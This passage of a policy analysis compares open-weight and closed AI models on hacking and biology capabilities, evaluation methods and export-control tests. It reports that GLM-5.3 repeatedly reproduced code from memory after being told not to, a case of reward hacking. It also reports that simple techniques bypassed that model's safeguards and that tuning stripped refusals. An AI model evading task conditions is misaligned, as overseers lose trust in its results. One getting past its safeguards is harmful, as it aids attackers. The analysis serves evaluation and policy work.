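Tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The tuned model still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had made extra training data for that skill.

Tuning made little difference in hacking. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access did not help much either. The model did not try to use its browser in 74% of runs, and found something useful in 4%. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI had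 already trained the model extensively on that kind of work.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold in either field, even after tuning. The company also found that at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

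OpenAI was judging its own product, but it let outsiders examine the method. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. It did not adopt in full the recommendation to use a stronger harness throughout. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was simple and their training data limited, so an attacker might do better.

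OpenAI also did not tune the rival open models, so its comparison underestimates what they could do and exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities already available in open models. This is the safer error if the aim is to avoid releasing something dangerous, but it would be a serious flaw in measuring the gap between open models.

The study is some evidence that expert tuning cannot quickly bring an open model up to the closed frontier. OpenAI had better methods than nearly any attacker, and gpt-oss still scored below o3 on most tests. But the study covers only one model, now 16 months old, which OpenAI had already trained extensively. A model whose developer had trained it less might have more room to improve.

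### Improvement after release

A developer can keep improving a closed model's harness and safeguards, but outsiders can do little to change the model. Once an open model's weights are public, thousands of people can write harnesses for it, train it on specialist data and publish the results. Its score on release day is therefore a lower bound on what people will eventually get the same weights to do. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, when nobody outside the company could have improved them.

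Suppose a government restricts a closed model with a score of 100, and an open model arrives four months later with a score of 97. Two months after that, outsiders add three points to the open model's score with a better harness. The closed model's lead has then lasted six months, and it ended without a new release. An analyst who looks only at release-day scores would miss this and keep waiting for the next open model. If the government was concerned about the original level of 100, better harnesses for the closed model do not change this result. They do affect the current gap, because they raise the closed model's score.

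Mavrin's harness appeared about eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. The model scored no higher with it than OpenAI had reported, but OpenAI had not disclosed its own harness or most of its tools. For much of those eight months, an outsider testing the model with an ordinary harness would have had good reason to think it much weaker than it was.

The most relevant claim about hacking comes from Iozzo's 2026 post on finding software flaws, *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. Iozzo ran open models first in Claude Code and then in another harness. The open models trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder targets, but "a good harness closes most of the gap". GLM-5.1 did best and matched Opus on every target. Because GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture. Z.ai, the model's developer,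 did that post-training, so the comparison shows how much can change without a new base model, but it doesn't show that outsiders could achieve the same result.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) is a post by the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source harness. The developer reports using the harness with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to reproduce well-known discoveries by frontier models and to find new flaws in widely used software. The post argues that this ability comes from the harness as well as from the most advanced models.

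These results make it risky to dismiss an open model because it did badly in a generic harness. They are less useful for deciding whether an open model can replace one like Mythos Preview. Iozzo compared the open models with Opus, even though Anthropic had already announced Mythos. An open model that finds some of the same flaws may also find fewer overall, take longer, or be unable to turn them into working attacks.

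### A minimum test protocol

Government evaluators have begun to agree on good practice. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary guidance in early 2026, and NAAIMES built on that draft. NAAIMES separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. The scoring should always be the same, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to see what each model can do. Applied to open and closed models, this suggests at least the following:

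1. **Define the capability and the scoring before testing.** Use the same graders for both models, and commit in advance to publishing every result.
2. **Keep some tasks for the final score.** NAAIMES suggests a few tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest for the reported result. The evaluator should not look at the last group until the adjustments are finished.
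3. **Use more than one harness.** Run both models in a common harness and each in the best one available for it. Report both comparisons, and spend similar amounts of staff time on each model.
4. **Raise the token limit until scores stop rising.** Publish the whole curve, and add a comparison at equal cost.
5. **Repeat every run.** Report the average success rate separately from the chance of at least one success in k attempts.
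6. **Check the hosting.** Run the open model at the precision its developer recommends, and reproduce a published score on a test that is not saturated. Record the host, the version and the settings.
7. **State which safeguards were on.** Test the closed model both as the public gets it and with system-level safeguards off. Test the open model both as released and, in a secure setting, in a form whose refusals do not limit its score.
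8. **Estimate the effect of further training.** Use a stated budget that a realistic attacker could afford, and give the leading rival open models the same treatment.
9. **Test again after a few months.** Include the best public harnesses and retrained versions.

Few evaluators can afford all of this for every model. The further training is the most expensive part, so it makes sense to reserve it for models that come close to a restricted capability in the cheaper tests. Repeated runs and a second harness cost much less, and without them a ten-point difference between two models may be due more to the test than to the models' capabilities.

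## The gap in dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, and then the US government, limited access to the Mythos models mainly because of their hacking ability. The lag that matters for such a decision is the time until an open-weight model can hack equally well, and an estimate based on general capability can be far off. For example, scaling01 forecast from general ECI scores that Chinese models would take eleven months to match Mythos Preview. But the worry about Mythos Preview was that it could build exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. By the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it on Anthropic's own test of that skill.

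A developer can improve one skill without improving the others much. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which was two months old. Z.ai then had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The business news site KrASIA described GLM-5.3 as progress in a narrow set of capabilities, not as evidence that Z.ai had overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI more broadly.

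The general lag overstates the hacking lag in some comparisons and understates it in others. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI put the average lag for general capability in early 2026 at four months, whereas Barry, using Epoch AI's separate scale for hacking, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The models, dates and methods differ, so these figures do not show whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. They do rule out estimating the hacking lag by adding a fixed number of months to the general lag or subtracting one from it.

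### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July 2026 analysis used two kinds of test. One is the set of 70 short tasks, each aimed at a specific skill. The other is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI reported results for a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

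| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on the range | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, but V4-Pro's result on the range does not fit that well. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the leading models for hacking even then, so the closed frontier had already passed V4-Pro's level by then.

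GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. On the range, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but stalled at step 11. AISI cannot tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not carry out a long plan. The answer would matter to a regulator because a human attacker working with the model could take over the planning.

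AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. But the range is much more like the automated attacks on whole networks that a government may fear. Such a government has to choose between a fairly solid estimate of four months for separate skills and a shakier estimate of seven months for the attacks it fears.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. The rapid progress AISI observed in closed models up to February 2026 may be part of the reason, since such progress shortens the lag by itself. In addition, the more recent estimate is based on only two models.

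GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from February after four months, but AISI warned that this lag did not predict how long open-weight models would need to match the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Those jumps were among the largest AISI had seen since it began testing.

### Kimi K3 and the severest exploits

A joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gave a first indication of the gap in dangerous capabilities. They published it on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. They could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

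One was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and tests how far the model can get in exploiting each one. Crashing the program is among the lowest stages, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions they choose on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models achieved it on an average of 20.

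Kimi K3 also ran The Last Ones. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

The assessment gives no lag in months, but its results support several estimates. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Measured from Mythos Preview's announcement on April 7 to July 27, the planned release date for Kimi K3's weights, the lag for completing the range once was less than four months. Open-weight models had not yet completed it reliably, so the lag for reliable completion was still growing, as was the lag for arbitrary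 code execution.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They did not conclude that it could attack well-defended networks. The Last Ones, the simulated network used for testing, has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route for the attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

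### Average scores and thresholds

Kimi K3's results look quite different depending on whether one looks at average scores or the number of complete successes. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for each flaw, with all 16 going to arbitrary code execution. If one model scores 8 on every flaw and another scores 16 on half of them and 0 on the rest, their averages show no capability gap, even though only the second model can take over a target.

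A restriction is usually a response to a threshold of this kind. Officials worry that a model can now do a particular thing, such as break into a company without expert help, rather than that it has gained six points on a hacking index. The relevant lag is therefore the lag for that specific ability.

Long attacks make thresholds especially sensitive to small improvements. If an attack has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, its chance of completing the attack is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 32 steps, the results are:

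| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

In this simplified picture, a model with a 93% chance of passing each step completes The Last Ones once in ten runs, while one with a 98% to 99% chance completes it six or seven times in ten. Real steps are not equally hard, and a model may get stuck at the same one every time, as GLM-5.2 seems to have done at step 11. Its completion rate can then jump even more suddenly, because learning to pass that one step lets it continue with the rest of the attack.

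Trend lines are therefore a poor guide to when an open-weight model will cross a threshold. An average lag changes slowly because it combines many tasks, but the lag in crossing a threshold ends the day a single model that crosses it is released. On July 23, Kimi K3 had achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 flaws. About five weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which later achieved it on seven of the same flaws in a Japanese government test that allowed one attempt at each.

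Z.ai could do this so quickly largely because it did not need a new base model. Training a base model takes a long time and a lot of computing power. Further training on a particular skill is quicker, and it suits exploits well because a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked. A regulator looking at GLM-5.2 in June would have seen no success at the highest level, but two months later Z.ai announced a model that had succeeded at that level.

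### What Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

The main evidence was a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that this was higher than the scores of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old.

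These claims were a reason to test the model but a weak basis for estimating the gap. CyberGym tests models on flaws that are already known, so a model may have seen some of them in training. The comparison with Fable 5 also depends on whether Z.ai used the public version, with its safeguards on. The 2,436 flaws show that GLM-5.3 can do useful security work, but the count can't be used to estimate the gap unless someone gives a closed model the same projects and budget. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, as one would expect if Z.ai had concentrated on finding flaws.

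### Outside evaluations of GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Four months before GLM-5.3's launch is mid-April, about when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. If CAISI counted back from the launch, an open-weight model had caught up with the jump that AISI said its July results could not predict.

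On September 29, Anthropic similarly concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. Anthropic also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

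Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The argument that a free rival is dangerous because it lacks safeguards favours both Anthropic's products and its policy of restricting Mythos. Anthropic also designed the tests and chose which of its models to compare. The finding about safeguards therefore deserves more caution, although other evaluators also reported that GLM-5.3 refused few requests. The finding about capability is easier to believe, because CAISI's estimate agrees with it and Anthropic gains less from admitting that a free model nearly equals one it had presented as exceptional. However, the comparison used Mythos Preview, which was almost six months old by then, and left out Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered to selected users since June.

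Barry's estimate for Epoch AI, published on October 16, is longer, at six to seven months. Epoch AI and CAISI use different tests, which may account for all of the difference. The estimates may also differ because each analyst measures the lag up to a different date. An open-weight model that equalled Mythos Preview and was released at the end of August would have had a release lag of just under five months, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview. By mid-October, the same model's standing lag would have been more than six months.

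### Multi-stage attacks and remembered code

The gap looks wider on long attacks. In October, the security firm Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model had to choose its own route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

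In a separate assessment, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios. The scenarios were not identical, so the 23% and 90% scores are not directly comparable, and the difference cannot be converted into months. Still, the difference is so large that the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain all of it. Irregular also said that GLM-5.3 was following a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That would suggest a lag of about eight months for the beginnings of this ability, although Irregular did not state a lag itself.

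Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the researchers had inserted into open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model used code it remembered from training. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

This is a form of contamination. A model that remembers the original code can notice where the test version differs from it. It has no such advantage with a flaw that has been in the code from the start, because there is no clean version to remember. A high score on inserted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model would find real ones. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

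GLM-5.3 had broken no rule in that test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did, and reached correct answers that way. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, or getting the expected result by evading the conditions of the task. Scoring only the final answer would have counted these runs as successes.

### Japan's test of GLM-5.3

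On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published the most detailed comparison of GLM-5.3 with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers it in full in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute had reported on October 2 that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that finding on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 was already available, and decided to repeat the test with the newer model.

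The institute used ExploitBench, allowing one attempt at each flaw and at most 300 exchanges between the model and its tools. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings in its harness that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it or whether its reasoning mode was on, and ran both GLM models again.

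| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached at least the third of five stages | Flaws on which it reached the highest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold without any change to the model. If the institute had published its first result, readers would have concluded that open-weight models were getting worse at building exploits. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it does not know which of them contributed to the increase.

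GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2, because the institute reused Opus 4.8's score from the earlier round. In July, CAISI had scored Opus 4.8 at 38% of the maximum instead of 33%, but that is still far below GLM-5.3's 52%. Z.ai reported a similar score for GLM-5.3, about 8.7 points (54%), and CAISI reported a higher one, about 9.8 points (61%), counting the best of three attempts at each flaw.

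All of these are close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with the April frontier on average score, but it was further behind at the top of the scale. It reached the highest stage on eight flaws and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them, whereas the best US models had achieved it on 20 in the joint assessment in July. Those models may have been newer than Mythos Preview, and they may have had more attempts. Even so, GLM-5.3's seven successes are enough to conclude that an open-weight model can now build the most severe kind of exploit.

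According to 日本時事新聞, the institute also cautioned that the test runs V8 on its own, without the protections of a complete browser, so success does not mean that a model can take over someone's computer. It added that the flaws are known, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them or even finished exploits. It also warned against treating a failure under one set of conditions as proof that an open-weight model lacks an ability.

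An experiment by Epoch AI, published the same day, partly answers the objection about complete browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing. The attacks exposed files on the computer of anyone who visited a prepared web page. These flaws were also known, and the developer had already published the fixes, but most users had not yet received them.

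### Whether GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, repeats an earlier statement that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos Preview's capability threshold "by all measures". That is true, or nearly true, for building exploits against known flaws. The statement is too strong for attacks on whole networks, where the main evidence is Irregular's three successes in 13, and Irregular's comparison was with a closed model other than Mythos Preview.

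A model can also cross a threshold in a test without causing the harm that the threshold stands for. Lambert points out that to use Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, a criminal would also have to set up a web page and get people to visit it. In early October, Lambert had seen little public sign that GLM-5.3 had changed much. By October 30, after a wave of reports of critical flaws, Lambert was less comfortable with that judgement but largely stood by it. Attackers and defenders were using many models at once, so neither the early calm nor the later wave of reports can be attributed to GLM-5.3.

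Closed models had improved in the meantime. On December 1, AISI published results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route planted by its designers. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI plans to test other developers' models later, so there is no open-weight result on this range yet. The general lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show how well that model would do on Zero Energy, or even whether it is better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

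A government that restricted a model for completing The Last Ones would thus face a very different lag from one that restricted a model for completing Zero Energy. The first open-weight success on The Last Ones came within four months, while the lag for Zero Energy has only just begun.

### Biology

A model's biological capabilities are harder to measure than its hacking capabilities. Evaluators can run an exploit on a computer to check whether it works, but showing that a model helps someone handle a virus takes a laboratory, trained supervisors and weeks of work. Most evaluators therefore use written questions, which test the model's knowledge and reasoning but not what a person can achieve with its answers.

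Comparisons of open and closed models on such questions suggest a small gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss also compared open models with the closed o3 in biology, but its results are in points, and SaferAI's "few months" is imprecise. Neither gives a regulator a figure for biology as well defined as AISI's four months for short hacking tasks.

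Refusals may matter more than the lag here. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. Someone with bad intentions might therefore get more help from the open model than from the public version of a stronger closed one, without removing any safeguards.

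The gap matters only if access to a model helps people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, who attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

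If the best models of the time gave novices no real help, it mattered little how soon open models would match them, because neither open nor closed models would have crossed the threshold that regulators feared. Estimates of the gap in months cannot show whether this was so, because they compare models only with each other.

However, the trial does not rule out that AI helped. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the study could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance, to 2.6.

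The result is also limited to novices and to models that are now well over a year old. Judging by the general lags, open-weight models have since passed those closed models, so the trial gives some evidence about what an older open model would add for a beginner. It gives no evidence about the closed models of late 2026, or about what a trained biologist could do with an open or closed model. A regulator considering restricting a current model because of biological risk would need a new trial, ideally with a third group using the best open-weight model. The difference between the open-model and closed-model groups would then measure what the restriction could prevent.

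## When an open model can replace a closed one

DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, yet Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That must be an exaggeration, but it is a useful warning that an open model with the same scores as a closed one may not be able to replace it. By August 2026 they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike R1, could do many of the coding and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

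An open-weight model is a substitute for a restricted one if a given user could use it instead for a given task, without more expense, effort or risk than they can bear. The futility argument holds only if the people who would have misused the closed model have such a substitute. Whether they do depends on their hardware, money, skill and need for secrecy as well as on the model.

### Foreign availability in export control law

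US export controls have raised a similar problem with machines for decades. If a foreign army can buy an equivalent machine elsewhere, banning the sale of the American one hurts the American manufacturer without weakening the army. The legal term for this is foreign availability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out four conditions that must all hold.

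| Condition | Legal definition |
|---|---|
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics named in the control list and is alike in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control |
| Available in fact | The country produces the item or can obtain it from a third country |
| Non-U.S. source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction |
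| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective in achieving its purpose; for "controlled countries" such as Russia and China, this means enough to meet their military needs |

Anyone can claim foreign availability by submitting evidence, such as catalogues, trade articles or eyewitness statements. The Commerce Department bureau that handles export licences gathers information from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, then makes a recommendation. The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months of the start of the assessment. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government must remove the national security control unless the President overrides the finding. After an override, the President must negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply. The government can keep controls it imposes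 for foreign policy reasons, whatever the Secretary finds.

The procedure dates from the Cold War, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now in NATO. Congress has replaced most of the 1979 Act behind it, but the regulation was still in the federal code in June 2026. For a time the law went further and more or less adopted the futility argument for unilateral national security controls. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred the United States from maintaining such a control unless the government had found that there was no foreign availability.

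### The case of plasma etching machines

Plasma etching machines help make the chips in products from flash memory to military radar. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI claimed that China already had machines comparable to those under U.S. export controls. Officials consulted exporters and other agencies, then visited a Chinese manufacturer of the machines and a chip factory that used one. In February 2015 they announced that Chinese machines were good enough and numerous enough to make the control ineffective (Federal Register, 2015).

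The control did not end at once, because the United States maintained it jointly with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries. In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed the control in September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's claim. According to Mondaq, the government again imposed licence requirements on dry etching equipment in October 2023, though not necessarily on the same machines.

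Older cases took even longer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, found that assessments took 16 months on average, although the law had envisaged 90 days. In testimony, GAO described a study of saws for cutting silicon wafers that reached a preliminary finding of foreign availability after nine months, but the saws were still under export control after 29 months. At Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 ECI points a year, the AI frontier advances about 19 points in 16 months, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A regulator would need a much faster procedure to use this test for AI.

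### Applying the test to models

The legal test ties quality to the purpose of the control, and this is its most useful part. If a government restricted Mythos Preview to stop people from building exploits, GLM-5.3 is comparable or nearly so. If the purpose was to prevent automated attacks on whole networks, the evidence does not yet show that GLM-5.3 is comparable. The two models' scores on a general index are irrelevant in either case. The US government made this kind of distinction in 1989, when it freed many personal computers for export to the Soviet bloc because Taiwan, India, China and Brazil already sold equivalents. Lachica reports in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (1989) that the government kept strict controls on certain graphics workstations even if they were only as powerful as the computers it had freed.

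An open-weight model is available in practice almost everywhere from the day its weights are released, which can be later than its launch. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27. Between those dates, Moonshot could still monitor everyone who used the model.

The requirement of a non-US source makes less sense for open weights. Amazon's Ergo would fail it because Amazon is American, but once someone abroad has downloaded Ergo, the Commerce Department can't take it back, just as it can't take back Kimi K3. A decision to restrict a model should depend on whether the government can still cut off the alternative. The President's duty to negotiate after an override is just as hard to apply to open weights. China could agree to stop future releases, but no agreement would recover weights that people have already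 copied.

For machines, sufficient quantity depends on how many a factory can produce. An open model can be copied freely once it is uploaded, so the scarce resource is the computing power to run it. How much computing power an attacker needs depends on the harm. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3's working Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford. Attacking thousands of organisations at once would take far more computing power.

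The legal test is also based on what a country can obtain, but restrictions on models are often meant to stop individuals. A criminal new to hacking may have only an old laptop, which cannot run Kimi K3, even if the country has plenty of data centres that can.

### Hardware, hosting and speed

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed to four bits each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 44 cards and leave no room for the model's working memory. At $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost $110,000. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but this mainly saves computation. They still slow down a great deal unless all the weights are in memory.

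Offenders can avoid this expense by renting machines or using a hosting company, but they then lose some of the privacy that makes open models attractive to them. A host can keep logs, respond to a police request or close an account.

Smaller models fit on a single consumer graphics card, such as the RTX 5090. In its newest estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that could run on one RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1, which had come out less than eight months before. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

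The estimate is now 16 months old, and one practitioner expects a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the forecast implies a lag of about two years before a gaming card can run a model that matches a closed frontier model. This is only a forecast, but people value GLM-5.2 for long coding and agent tasks, and its performance on those may be harder for small models to match than performance on the tests Epoch AI used.

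Home hardware is also slow. At 40 tokens a second, a model needs almost three days to write ten million tokens. The delay matters to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before users install the fix, and to a defender in the middle of an attack, but it may not matter to someone searching old code for flaws.

### Price and reliability

In AISI's tests, open models differed in price from each other as much as they did from closed ones. A 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

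Comparing only tasks that both models always solve leaves out the cost of failure. Suppose a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each failed run costs the user a further F, for instance in wasted time or a greater risk of arrest. If the runs are independent, the user needs 1/p runs on average for one success, so the expected cost per success is

(c + (1 − p)F) / p

Suppose a closed model costs $85 a run and succeeds 60% of the time, and an open one costs $1.19 a run and succeeds 10% of the time. If failures cost nothing beyond the run itself, a success costs $142 on average with the closed model and $12 with the open one. If each failure costs another $16, the closed model is slightly cheaper. At $1,000 per failure, a success costs about $800 with the closed model and $9,000 with the open one.

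The success rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a cheap, unreliable model can be a good substitute for one job and a bad one for another. A criminal looking for flaws in a downloaded program can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, but a failed step inside a company's network may alert the defenders. Failures cost legitimate users money too, since a few minutes spent checking a false report can use up $16 of an engineer's time.

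### Licences and trust

Licences seldom affect whether an open model can replace a closed one. Criminals ignore them, and a hospital running Kimi K3 for its own use would not need the separate agreement that large hosting companies need.

Distrust of the supplier can rule out a model that is otherwise good enough. Sharma compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecoms business, and argues that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell related products and make customers dependent. But a closed American model can become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not rely fully on technology that Washington can turn off. It adds that Beijing also seems to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. A user who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them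 if either government restricts access, but may not get the next version.

### Three users

A novice criminal who wants to break into a company needs a model that can do almost the whole job, because a novice can't take over when it gets stuck. Open models are weakest at this kind of task. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, and someone without training may also struggle to set up a harness or notice when the model is wrong. For such a novice, the best open model is still a poor substitute for the best closed one with its safeguards off. It is a good substitute for writing scam emails, but much older models are too, so restricting a frontier model would make little difference to that crime.

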